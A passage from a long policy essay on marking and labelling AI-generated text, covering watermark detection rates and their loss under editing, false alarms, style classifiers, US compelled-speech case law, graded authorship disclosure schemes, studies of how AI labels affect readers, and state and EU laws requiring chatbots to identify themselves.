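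Suppose an editor who doesn't know the key replaces one token in ten. Each score depends on five tokens, the one being scored and the four before it, so it is unaffected only if all five are unchanged. The probability of that is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. The other scores become coin tosses again, and the bias shrinks from 0.125 to about 0.074. The threshold falls to that level only when the passage has about 423 tokens. The length needed grows with the inverse square of the bias, so changing a tenth of the text nearly triples it.

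The same formulas give the chance of detecting a marked passage at other lengths. The invented post about the hospital has about 40 tokens, but only 36 can be scored because a token needs four others before it.

| Scored tokens | Average score needed | Marked passages caught, unedited | Marked passages caught after one token in ten changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 (the hospital post) | 0.753 | 4% | 1% |
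| 200 | 0.607 | 70% | 17% |
| 400 | 0.576 | 98% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 0.548 | Nearly 100% | 95% |

The threshold formula is cautious, and real watermarks combine several rounds of scores, so working detectors can work with less text. But in real text, the model often has less choice than between two equally likely tokens. In a simulation by Delbianco and colleagues, halving the average bias roughly quadrupled the text the detector needed. They also built a detector that could return "inconclusive". With one token in ten replaced, it confirmed the watermark in 24 per cent of marked documents of 200 tokens and 90 per cent of those of 3,200 tokens.

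On these figures, an unedited passage starts to have a good chance of being detected at roughly 200 tokens, the EU code's threshold. An edited passage would have to be much longer. A provider can therefore comply with the duty to mark and still be unable to recognise much of its own text.

### What Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have built

Google's researchers tested SynthID-Text on about 20 million live Gemini responses and reported in *Nature* in 2024 that user feedback showed no statistically significant loss of quality. The trial addressed the worry that watermarks would make chatbots write worse, but regulators can learn little from it about how often a detector would catch an answer that someone had copied and reworked.

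OpenAI took longer to adopt a watermark, and not only for technical reasons. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2024, in an article quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, that the company had been ready for about a year to release a method of detecting ChatGPT's writing. Staff had by then debated it for roughly two years. According to Fábrega and colleagues, one reported reason for holding it back was that a watermark might reduce use of ChatGPT. If only one company marks its text, it risks losing customers to its rivals, which is an argument for a legal duty that covers every company.

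Anthropic was the first of the two to act after the EU's marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026. That month it began marking Claude's text and images for users worldwide, according to *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026). The text watermark is a version of SynthID, according to Information Age. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models that support the watermark, including some released before the duty began.

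Anthropic warns that the watermark may be unreliable for six of the older models if a developer changes settings such as "temperature", which controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks the most likely token, leaving few choices that can carry the watermark.

OpenAI announced its own watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026, and planned to add it over the following weeks to the text that eligible users of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, receive in the EU. Developers anywhere who build on OpenAI's models can turn it on, but it is off by default. A long answer from Claude should therefore carry a mark in both the EU and the US, while a ChatGPT answer would ordinarily carry one only in the EU.

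Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's figures for how well the watermark works. With a target false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector found the watermark in about 80 per cent of 200-token passages about psychology and about 95 per cent of 400-token passages. Rates were "substantially lower" for mathematics, where the wording is less flexible. Once a quarter of the words had changed, detection fell to 17 per cent. The worked example helps explain this drop. TextGrain also bases each score on the four preceding tokens, so if a quarter of the tokens change at random, only 0.75⁵, or 24 per cent, of the scores stay intact.

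OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". The evidence supports that description, but the 80 per cent detection rate undermines the view that text watermarks are useless. A news agency that received 1,000 unedited 200-token passages from ChatGPT could expect to identify about 800, if OpenAI gave it access to the detector and the passages resembled those in the psychology test.

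### What survives editing

Independent tests published in 2026 support OpenAI's claim that light editing damages a text watermark much less than rewriting does. *ByteMark* (2026) tested several watermarks after deleting 15 per cent of the words at random or inserting the same number of random tokens. SynthID still separated marked from human text almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.99. The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen marked text a higher score than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

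A detector can have a high AUC and still a low detection rate. If editing lowers the scores of all the marked passages, they may still score higher than human text but fall below the threshold that the provider set using unedited text. *ByteMark* warns of this. The provider could lower the threshold, but would then flag more people who wrote their own text.

*VOW* (2026) compared several watermarks and found that none remained reliably detectable after a language model paraphrased the marked text, while replacing words with synonyms did less damage. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) examines whether courts could rely on watermarks. In its tests, SynthID's detector initially identified only 20 per cent of the marked texts and classed most of the rest as uncertain. Of the 59 texts it identified, 58 lost the mark after a paraphrase. The paper also cites an earlier test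 in which SynthID's detection rate fell to about 50 per cent after one kind of paraphrasing and 23 per cent after translation.

These results matter for honest users as well as forgers, because people routinely translate press releases and tighten drafts. A company might publish chatbot text after such edits, with no wish to hide its origin, and still leave nothing a detector could find.

How well a watermark survives editing depends on its design. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, proved that textGrain is harder to detect after editing than some earlier designs when the model has little choice of next token. As a rough guide, in a text of 10,000 tokens where the likeliest token has a 90 per cent chance at each step, textGrain becomes undetectable when fewer than about 10 per cent of the tokens keep their mark, whereas a design in which the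 key fully determines each token remains detectable down to about 3 per cent.

TextGrain deliberately leaves the model some randomness, so that the same prompt can still produce different answers. But Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee found another scheme that preserves as much randomness and remains detectable where textGrain is not, so they trace textGrain's weakness to a detail of its construction. Better engineering might therefore recover some of the lost detectability. OpenAI says that textGrain matched or outperformed the other methods, including SynthID, in OpenAI's own tests.

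### False alarms

A watermark should in theory be safer for innocent writers than a classifier, because the provider can calculate how often unmarked text would match the key by chance. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten watermarking methods, seven for text and three for images, each with 1,000 randomly chosen keys, and found that the real false-positive rate was often higher than the advertised one.

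One cause is that the guarantee usually holds for the average key, while a provider uses a single key for everything. Suppose nine keys in ten never flag human writing and the tenth flags 10 per cent of it. The average is the promised 1 per cent, but a provider using the tenth key would wrongly flag one human text in ten. Keys have high false-positive rates when they happen to give high scores to common phrases. Basing each score on four preceding tokens, as SynthID and textGrain do, makes this rarer, except in repetitive text such as computer code. For textGrain, the average false-positive rate stayed near 1 per cent, but some keys had more than twice that.

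Another weakness of SynthID's main detector is that no formula exists for its threshold, so engineers have to set it by running the detector on a sample of unmarked text. Dao and colleagues used 10,000 ordinary web passages. On similar web text, the false-positive rate stayed close to its target for almost every key. On code written without AI, every key missed the target, and the average key flagged over a third of the code samples. Across the 12 collections of text they tested, the detector kept to its false-positive target on about half and exceeded it with every key on the others. It also became less accurate the more years separated the calibration sample from the text being checked.

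Dao and colleagues do not know exactly which detectors the companies run. They rebuilt textGrain's detector from OpenAI's technical report and assumed that Google uses a version of its published SynthID detector. They recommend a much stricter threshold. To keep the actual false-positive rate within 1 per cent, a provider would flag a text only if an unmarked text had no more than a 0.0025 per cent chance of scoring as high. This solved the problem for every watermark with a calculable threshold, and textGrain still caught 99.9 per cent of 1,000-token texts. Detection fell more for short passages, and the remedy does not work for SynthID's main detector because there is no formula for calculating its threshold.

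When most texts are unmarked, a small difference in a detector's false-positive rate can greatly change the share of accusations that are false. Suppose a testing company checks 10,000 short exam answers, of which 500 carry a watermark. A detector that catches 80 per cent of marked answers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would flag 400 marked answers and 95 unmarked ones, so about one accusation in five would be false. If the company's key had a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, about one in three would be false.

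This supports the EU code's limits on access to text detectors, but it is a weaker reason to leave text unmarked. A fact-checker who treats a positive result as a lead and then looks for other evidence can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a disciplinary hearing.

### Two proofs about what is impossible

People who think text marking is hopeless often cite two mathematical results, which Delbianco and colleagues summarise. One is a proof by Zhang and colleagues (2024) that no watermark can withstand every attacker. The proof assumes an attacker who can judge whether a changed version is still as good as the original, and who can make small changes that usually preserve its quality. Such an attacker can keep changing the content until the watermark disappears, without making the content worse.

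The proof rules out only a mark that nobody can remove, so a mark might still survive ordinary copying. Its assumptions apply to images as well as text, since someone can judge and alter a picture in the same way. A law requiring an unremovable mark would therefore be impossible to comply with in any medium.

Sadasivan and colleagues set a limit on any detector, including one that uses no watermark. It depends on how different AI writing is from human writing. They measure the difference with a number *d*, called the total variation distance, which is 0 if a model produces every possible passage exactly as often as people do and 1 if the two never produce the same passage. The best possible detector then has:

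AUC ≤ ½ + *d* − ½*d*²

If *d* is 0.5, the AUC cannot exceed 0.875, and a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent can catch at most 51 per cent of AI texts. If *d* is 0.1, the limits are 0.595 and 11 per cent. As models get better at imitating people, *d* should shrink and classifiers should get worse.

The proof does not establish how large *d* is for current models, so researchers have to measure it. Longer passages have a larger *d* because small differences in writing habits add up over many sentences, so a detector may do well on a 2,000-word essay and fail on a 30-word post by the same model. A watermark lets providers increase *d* on purpose. It makes marked text statistically different from human text for anyone with the key, however well the model imitates people, but editing the text reduces *d* again.

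### Classifiers that judge by style

Unlike a watermark, an AI-text classifier does not need the provider's cooperation, so it could in principle recognise text from a model whose developer adds no mark. But it relies on words and structures that are common in AI text, and people also use them.

OpenAI withdrew its classifier for AI-written text in 2023 because of its low accuracy. In the same year, Liang and colleagues found that the detectors they tested were much more likely to mistake a person's essay for AI writing if English was not the writer's first language. People writing in a second language may use a smaller vocabulary and more predictable phrases, which makes their writing look more like a machine's. Because the errors were not random, a detector that wrongly flagged one of a student's essays would be likely to wrongly flag the next.

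Newer classifiers are much better. Dao and colleagues describe commercial tools such as Pangram and GPTZero as "extremely successful in many domains", but note that the tools have no guaranteed false-positive rate. Each company trains its tool on examples of human and AI writing and measures errors on examples it held back. The measured rate applies to writing like those examples, so a school checking chemistry reports cannot assume it will get the same rate.

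According to the companies' own reports, GPTZero has its highest false-positive rate on short documents, and Pangram's latest version flags some peer reviews that people wrote and then polished with AI. Whether those flags are errors depends on how much AI help makes a text "AI-generated", a question legislators cannot settle by requiring better software.

Classifiers and watermark detectors also support different conclusions. A watermark points to one provider, and its absence shows very little, because the writer may have used another company's model or removed the mark by editing. A classifier covers many models, but its only evidence is that a text resembles their output. Neither method shows whether the claims in a text are true.

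### Searching a provider's records

A provider could instead keep a copy of everything its system writes and search the archive when someone asks about a passage. Providers already search their own records when they investigate covert influence campaigns.

A search for identical text fails when a single word changes, but a search by meaning can still find a match. Software converts each stored passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for the passage whose numbers are closest to those of the text being checked. Because a paraphrase keeps the meaning, this search may recognise text after a watermark has disappeared.

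The same tolerance causes errors. If thousands of people ask a chatbot for a post opposing the closure of a county hospital, the archive will contain thousands of posts that resemble one a nurse wrote herself. A larger archive will produce more coincidental matches, especially for short texts on popular subjects. A match would also not prove who wrote the words first, because a user can paste somebody else's article into a chatbot and ask for a light edit.

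A European Commission study (2026) compares methods of identifying AI text by criteria that include resilience to editing and how easily outsiders can check a text. Searches of a provider's records seem strong on the first criterion but weak on the second, because only the provider can run the search and outsiders have to trust the answer. A watermark is better for privacy because it does not require the provider to keep its users' writing.

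### How text compares with pictures and sound

Text's weaknesses justify an exemption only if marks in other media are substantially better. Dao and colleagues applied the same statistical test to image watermarks, and the table shows six of their ten methods. They set each threshold on one collection, aiming for a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, then tested it on others. A key failed if its rate exceeded 1.5 per cent. The table gives each watermark's worst result across all the collections. The last two columns show how many marked items the detector caught, using texts of 1,000 tokens.

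| Watermark | Medium | Keys that failed on the worst collection | Marked items caught | Marked items caught at the stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Maryland | Text | 24% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| SynthID's main detector | Text | 100% | 100% | Not possible |
| textGrain (rebuilt) | Text | 5% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Tree-Ring | Image | 40% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Stable Signature | Image | 26% | 100% | 99.9% |
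| VideoSeal | Image | 12% | 100% | 100% |

Watermarks can be detected in long, unedited text about as reliably as in pictures. Image watermark detectors also produce false alarms, for example when engineers set the threshold on everyday photographs and then check chest X-rays. The results do not support a general claim that only images can be reliably marked. However, a text can be too short to hold a mark, while a picture has millions of values however small its message. People also rewrite text much more routinely than they redraw pictures.

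Marks on pictures and recordings can also be lost. OpenAI warns that metadata can disappear when people upload a file, resize it or take a screenshot. Compression, cropping and added noise can weaken a picture's watermark, and OpenAI says that an audio clip may be too short or too heavily altered for its tool to recognise. That could be true of the twelve-second clip of the candidate's cloned voice, though a recording of that length still contains far more data than a 30-word post.

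Companies show more confidence in marks on pictures and sound than in marks on text when they decide who may use their detectors. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a public tool that checks images and, since July, audio. OpenAI limits its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". Anthropic offers anyone a free checker for the signed metadata in files that Claude makes, but restricts its text detector to groups such as regulators, news media and fact-checkers.

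In every medium, a forger can use a model that adds no mark. Many developers publish image, voice and language models that anyone can run at home, where the provider has no control over the output. Some watermarks, including Stable Signature for images and GaussMark for text, are built into the model itself and are harder to switch off, but the developer has to choose to include them. Brookings, an American research institute, concluded that the realistic aim is to make evasion harder, so that people can identify most content from popular models. It expected watermarks to be of limited use where the stakes are high.

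The people most determined to deceive are therefore the least likely to leave a text watermark. Detectors will mostly find long passages by people who had no reason to hide their use of AI, some of whom may have written the original themselves. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that press officers who use Claude only to tidy or translate their own drafts could end up with an AI mark in the finished text.

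## The case against labelling writing: free speech, mixed authorship and what labels do

A press officer who tidies her own draft with Claude may never notice the watermark in the finished text, but she would notice having to print "written with AI" above it. Opponents of compulsory labels would object to them even if software could identify machine writing perfectly. They argue that such labels force people to speak, misdescribe text that a person and a machine produced together, and either do little for readers or make them distrust honest writing.

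### Compelled speech and the unsigned leaflet

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak as well as a right to speak. Courts therefore normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that compel speech, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress.

This protection extends to statements of fact that the law requires people to make. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court considered a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached the charities. Although the figure was accurate and many donors would have wanted it, the Court struck the requirement down because a fundraiser's request for money is bound up with the charity's message, and a compulsory fact changes that message. The Court suggested that the state publish the figures itself. It added in a footnote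 that a state may still make fundraisers disclose that they are professionals. Supporters of AI labels could cite that footnote, since "a machine helped to write this" is also a short fact about the source of a message.

Advertisers have less protection. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but hadn't mentioned that they might owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require the missing information because it was "factual and uncontroversial" and reasonably related to preventing deception. In 2018, the Court refused to apply this looser test to a California law that made pregnancy clinics post notices about state-funded services, including abortion. Some legal scholars expect the Court to narrow the test further. Under current precedent, a state would have a fair chance of making a hotel disclose that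 a chatbot wrote its advertisements, but much more trouble imposing the same duty on a nurse who hands out leaflets against closing the county hospital.

The Supreme Court has decided a case close to the nurse's. In April 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax at a public meeting in Ohio. Some were unsigned, and the state fined her $100 under a law that required political literature to carry the issuer's name and address. The Court overturned the fine in 1995, according to the FEC's summary, *McIntyre v. Ohio*. Ohio argued that a name helps voters judge a message, but the Court replied that a name does not help when it belongs to a private citizen they have never heard of. It also noted that Ohio already had laws against fraud and libel.

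An AI label would not have revealed McIntyre's name. Stewart and Littau, in *The Right to Lie with AI?*, therefore think that such disclosures would deter few speakers and that disclosure rules are the part of the state deepfake laws most likely to survive in court. Enforcement could still threaten anonymity, because to prove that an unsigned leaflet should have carried a label, officials would have to find the writer and examine her drafts or her chatbot account.

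FIRE, a free-speech group, takes a stricter view in *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, arguing that a government compels speech whether it demands an opinion, a fact "or even just metadata". FIRE accepts some narrow exceptions, such as country-of-origin labels on meat, but thinks none of them would allow a rule covering AI-generated speech in general, because such a rule is not aimed at any particular problem. It also predicts that labels would make honest users look deceptive and that people would assume unlabelled fakes were genuine.

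Brown reports that the philosophers Chomanski and Lauwaert worry about officials' motives, because if labels make people trust a message less, a government gains by checking its critics' messages for AI use and ignoring its allies'. This danger would be greater for text than for pictures, because officials would have less evidence of how somebody wrote a paragraph and could more easily accuse anyone they chose.

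### Recordings are speech too

The Supreme Court extended First Amendment protection to films in 1952, so compelled-speech doctrine protects video as well as writing. FIRE testified against Washington's HB 1170, which required hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio but did not mention text. In August 2026 the satirical website The Babylon Bee challenged New Mexico's disclosure rule for AI-generated satire. It complained that a label "spoils the joke", according to The New York Sun's *Babylon Bee Sues New Mexico Over Law Requiring Disclosures on AI-Generated Satire*. The judge who struck down California's AB 2839 had accepted a similar complaint about a video.

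Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, warn that courts may strike down broad disclosure duties on expressive content. One of their examples is California's SB 942, from which legislators had already removed text. If legislators had removed text to protect free speech, they would have had the same reason to remove video.

Courts have also applied strict scrutiny to rules about the source of written messages. Texas prosecutors charged John Morgan Stafford with sending text messages that seemed to come from a Republican or conservative campaign. In 2023 a state appeals court held that the law behind the charge was unconstitutional, Stewart and Littau report. The court accepted that Texas had a compelling interest in honest political debate, but found that the state had offered only "common sense" as evidence that it needed the law. The same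 section of the election code contains the 2019 ban on deepfake videos, which Stafford did not challenge. Texas would face the same demand for evidence if it had to defend that ban.

Some scholars deny that a language model's output is speech. In 2025 a federal judge hearing a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that it was. But this argument would do little to help a state that wanted labels on published text. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues explain that when a person publishes a chatbot's words, the First Amendment generally protects her as it would if she had found the words anywhere else.

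Free-speech law can still justify a difference of degree between rules for text and rules for recordings, because a court applying strict scrutiny considers how much harmless speech a law burdens. A rule on realistic fake recordings of real people covers relatively little speech, and much of it could mislead someone. A rule on AI-assisted writing would cover far more, including cover letters, recipes and church newsletters. *The Reported Engagement with AI Level (REAL) Rating* (Goumiri, Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry estimate that up to 74 per cent of new web pages contain some AI-generated content. The estimate comes from a marketing firm, and "some" could mean one sentence, but even half that figure would make a general labelling rule very broad. This is a reason to draft a text rule narrowly, for example by limiting it to paid political messages, but not necessarily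 to exempt text altogether.

### Writing that is partly a machine's

Labelling a text "AI-generated" implies that it either is or is not a machine's work. According to Brown's summary, the philosopher Fisher favours labels because someone who uses a chatbot to produce a text leaves too many detailed choices to the model to be its sole author. But Fisher accepts that someone who pastes the text into her own social media post adopts it as her own speech. Brown asks why posting a deepfake would not count as adopting it in the same way. Fisher's exception matters a great deal for writing because people publish much AI text by pasting it under their own names.

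Two proposals from 2026 would replace the yes-or-no label with a graded one. Goumiri and colleagues, who work for the non-profit Real Good AI, use a single scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full AI), modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Spell-checking is level 1. Asking a chatbot for ideas or an outline is level 2, and having it lightly edit some passages is level 3. At level 4, the AI contributes as much as a human co-author. A document copied whole from a chatbot is level 5, even if a person edits it afterwards.

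Xexéo (2026) argues in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* that one scale cannot describe how a text was written with AI. The proposal rates each document, section or paragraph separately on how far AI changed the wording and structure, how the text originated, and how thoroughly somebody checked it. Three optional scales cover why the writer used AI, who controlled the process, and whether anyone could reconstruct it from records.

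Four invented letters to the editor about the hospital show how differently the two schemes work. All four writers used AI, so a rule based only on AI use would give the letters the same label.

| How the letter came about | Goumiri and colleagues' level | Purpose of the AI use, in Xexéo's terms |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse writes it and an AI tool corrects her spelling | 1 | Correcting language |
| A nurse writes it in Spanish, then checks and sends a chatbot's English translation | 5, on a literal reading | Transforming existing text |
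| A consultant gets his arguments and outline from a chatbot, then writes every sentence himself | 2 | Conceptual support |
| A consultant sends a chatbot's letter without reading it | 5 | Generating new text |

The single scale puts the nurse who used a translator at the same level as the consultant who sent his letter unread, and three levels above the consultant who took his arguments from AI. Xexéo's scheme separates these cases. It treats conceptual support as especially important, because AI may have shaped an argument even if a person rewrote every sentence.

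This approach is complex, and Xexéo admits that many scales could tire writers, produce inconsistent ratings and give a false impression of precision. Xexéo's own paper is rated as a product of repeated conversation with AI that a person fully reviewed, but the rating is useful only to readers who know the scheme. Both proposals also rely on writers to rate themselves honestly, and the consultant has a strong incentive to claim level 0.

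Graded disclosure may suit academic publishing better than politics, because a journal knows who its authors are and can reject their work, while nobody has comparable power over a leaflet or an anonymous post. Guidance from the engineering society IEEE asks authors to identify which sections contain AI-generated content and how extensively they used the system. Since March 2026, Brazil's national research council has required the researchers it supports to declare any use of generative AI and state which tool they used and why.

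The European Union avoids part of the difficulty by not requiring a label on text that a person has reviewed and taken responsibility for. In Xexéo's terms, disclosure then depends on how carefully someone checked the text, regardless of who or what drafted it.

Edited photographs raise the same problem of mixed authorship. On Goumiri and colleagues' scale, a picture is level 3 if AI has filled in something at its edge and level 4 if the filled-in part is central. When Meta ran into this problem with its "Made with AI" label, it softened the label rather than exempting pictures. Mixed authorship alone therefore does not explain why rules exempt only text.

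Edits are easier to judge in photographs than in writing, because an ordinary photograph records a scene. An editor can ask whether a change alters what viewers will believe they are seeing. Removing a lamp post from a picture of a donor dinner does not matter much, but adding a guest does. For writing, the nearest equivalent is to ask whether AI changed the meaning. That works when someone has asked a chatbot to polish a finished draft, but not when a letter took shape over twenty exchanges with a chatbot, because there was never an original to compare it with.

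### What labels do to readers

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read a message, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes or importing prescription drugs. The researchers had corrected any factual errors. Some participants saw a label saying that an expert AI model had written the message, others saw one crediting a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

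The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label made almost no difference. People who saw it moved 0.11 points more than those who saw no label, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more. Even at the lower end of that range, the label would have reduced the messages' effect by less than a fifth. It also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they meant to share it. Most people noticed the label, since 94.6 per cent of those shown it believed AI was the author. Older participants were a partial exception, and moved about 3 points less when the label named AI than when it named a human expert.

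The design may have favoured this result. The label described the AI as an expert, which a campaign's disclaimer would not do. The researchers also chose topics on which few people hold firm views, and asked for arguments based on evidence and expert opinion. A reader who finds such an argument convincing has little cause to reject it on learning that an AI wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues expect that a label might matter more for personal, human-sounding messages.

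*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reviews experiments on AI labels and disclosure that gave mixed results. In one, people who learned that an adviser was an AI rated it as less competent, but they thought no worse of its advice and were just as willing to use it. In another, people preferred vaccine messages labelled as coming from human authorities, such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to messages labelled as AI-written. In a third, identical arguments were less persuasive when attributed to an AI than when attributed to a human, especially a human expert. But when researchers matched messages to the recipient's personality, disclosing that AI had written them made little difference.

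Labels can also reduce belief in true statements. Altay and Gilardi ran two experiments on news headlines with almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people think it less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Participants distrusted the labelled headlines because they assumed that AI had written them entirely, without human supervision. A yes-or-no label therefore misleads readers when a person and AI wrote the text together.

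These results probably differ because readers have to take a newspaper's word for what a headline says, so doubts about its origin matter, whereas they can assess the reasons in an argument for themselves. The written post about the donor dinner is more like a headline, because readers have to trust that a guest was there. A label could usefully make voters wonder whether the guest existed, but it would raise the same doubt about a real guest who had asked a chatbot to improve her spelling.

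Research on labelled pictures suggests a clearer benefit. Wittenberg, who led the comparison of video with transcripts, and other colleagues later ran two experiments in which about 7,500 Americans saw social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. Every label they tested reduced belief in the claim the image supported, but labels that only identified the content as AI-made did little to reduce engagement with the posts. The results are consistent with the argument that recordings serve as evidence, because a viewer who learns that a picture is synthetic can no longer treat it as proof. But the experiments used only misleading images, so they cannot show whether labels also reduce belief in true claims illustrated with AI pictures, as they do for true headlines.

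Some evidence supports FIRE's prediction that labels make unlabelled fakes more credible. Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that putting warnings on some false headlines led people to rate false headlines without warnings as more accurate. Those warnings were about truth, not AI, but people could make the same mistake with AI labels. The risk is greater for text, because so much AI writing would escape labelling.

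These findings make it harder for an American state to defend a rule requiring labels on political writing. If labels do not affect readers' judgement, the state will struggle to show that it needs the rule. If they make readers doubt true statements, a court would weigh that burden on honest speakers against the rule.

### The cost to honest writers

Disclosure can damage the writer's reputation even when it doesn't change the message's effect. Schilke and Reimann (2025) report 13 experiments in which people trusted professors, managers, analysts and others less if they disclosed using AI, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust fell further if someone else revealed the AI use. A writer who expects to be caught therefore has reason to disclose, but someone writing a short text has little reason to expect that, so the penalty for disclosure would fall mainly on scrupulous writers.

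People writing in a second language have particular reason to worry about labels, because many use AI to correct or translate their own work. Xexéo counts the removal of language barriers among AI's main benefits. A general label would put the Spanish-speaking nurse's letter in the same category as a consultant's automated propaganda, while a native speaker with the same opinions could write without AI and avoid the label. If officials enforced the rule with AI-text classifiers, which misjudge second-language writers more often than others, some of these writers would also be suspected of using AI for text they wrote without it.

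It is uncertain how strong this stigma is. Neither Gallegos and colleagues nor Altay and Gilardi compared native with non-native writers, and readers might be more forgiving of a label that said "translated with AI". Such precise wording would help most where readers assume the worst, as they did with headlines. But it would also require the nurse to tell strangers that English is not her first language, which she may want to keep private.

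### A mark that readers never see

A hidden mark avoids many of these problems. The watermark in a long answer from Claude shows only that one company's system probably produced much of the wording, not who had the ideas, checked the facts or should count as the author. Readers do not see it, so it cannot put them off a true statement or make them think less of a non-native writer. Labels may also fail to weaken an argument, but a hidden mark is not meant to do that. A researcher could use it to estimate how many of the long comments in a public consultation came from one model, and a platform could use it to find accounts publishing long articles from the same source.

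FIRE objects to compulsory metadata too, but the law would place the duty on the company that sells the tool, and courts may be more tolerant of that. A federal judge has refused to block a California law that makes AI developers disclose what they trained their models on. The state is now asking the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision against the developer xAI, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Because a text watermark lies in the choice of words, a company could also argue that a compulsory one forces its software to prefer some words over others in a customer's own letter. The argument is weaker for an image, where the changes are invisible.

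Stewart and Littau prefer voluntary watermarking, which avoids the constitutional problem. Anthropic already does this with Claude's text in the United States.

Whether a mark threatens a writer's anonymity depends on what it contains. A mark that identifies only the provider would not have helped Ohio identify who wrote McIntyre's leaflets. A mark with a unique identifier for each output, like the one California requires in images, video and audio, could lead investigators to a particular account if the provider kept the necessary records.

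A hidden mark also protects writers only while few people can read it. Stewart and Littau hope that platforms will scan content for watermarks and add visible labels when users post it. If platforms did that with text, the nurse's translated letter would carry an AI label, and she would have no chance to explain that she wrote the original herself.

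## Governing language-model text without marking it

If platforms turned hidden marks into visible labels, a letter that a nurse wrote and had a chatbot translate would get the same label as a chatbot's letter that a consultant sent unread. A law that requires chatbots to identify themselves avoids this problem because it applies while a machine is talking to somebody and does not affect letters that people send. Several American states and the European Union have such laws, and most of them treat typed and spoken conversations alike.

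### Laws that make a machine identify itself

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), in force since July 2019, was the first such law in an American state. It forbids using an undisclosed bot to communicate with people online if the user intends both to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity and to knowingly deceive them about the content of its messages, in order to make a sale or influence a vote. The law therefore does not forbid a campaign bot that poses as a local farmer but quotes only accurate hospital budgets, or one that lies about the hospital but discloses that it is a bot.

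California's bot law specifies no penalty. Individuals cannot sue under it directly, but regulators and plaintiffs may try to use the state's unfair competition law, according to Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*.

California's law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), applies regardless of intent. It covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The operator must give a clear notice if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. Users the operator knows are minors must always get the notice and, by default, a reminder at least every three hours. An earlier version, analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have required operators to notify every user at the start of each conversation and every three hours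 after that.

Other laws set the trigger differently.

| Law | Trigger | Duty | Penalty or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2019 bot law | Intent to deceive people about the bot and its message, to sell or to influence a vote | Clear disclosure that it is a bot | None named; unfair-competition claims are possible |
| California, SB 243 | A reasonable person would think a companion chatbot was human; always for known minors | Clear notice; three-hourly reminders for known minors | Injured people can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
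| Utah, 2024, amended 2025 | A consumer clearly asks, or a licensed professional uses AI in a high-risk exchange such as medical advice | Disclosure that it is AI | Fines of up to $2,500 per violation |
| Maine, 2025 | A reasonable consumer might take a business's chatbot for a person | Clear notice | Unfair-trade penalties of up to $10,000 for each intentional violation |
| New York, 2025 | Any conversation with an AI companion | Notice at the start, at most once a day, and every three hours in long conversations | Up to $15,000 a day |
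| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | An AI system meant to interact directly with people, unless its nature is obvious | Design the system so that people know by the first interaction | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Utah's general rule costs businesses little, but consumers who don't suspect they are talking to a machine won't ask whether they are. New York's is the simplest to enforce, because an inspector only has to open a conversation and check for the notice. The Maine and California tests depend on what a reasonable person would believe, so the duty should cover more chatbots as their writing becomes more like a person's.

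California added to its rules in September 2026. From January 2027, AB 1609 will forbid companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue from presenting a customer service chatbot as human, on the telephone as well as online. They must also connect a customer who asks for a person within 15 minutes, or book a callback within one business day, according to Faisal (2026) in *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent*. SB 1119 amends the companion law from July 2027. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that it requires operators to verify ages, submit to independent child-safety audits and set default limits on how long a child can chat.

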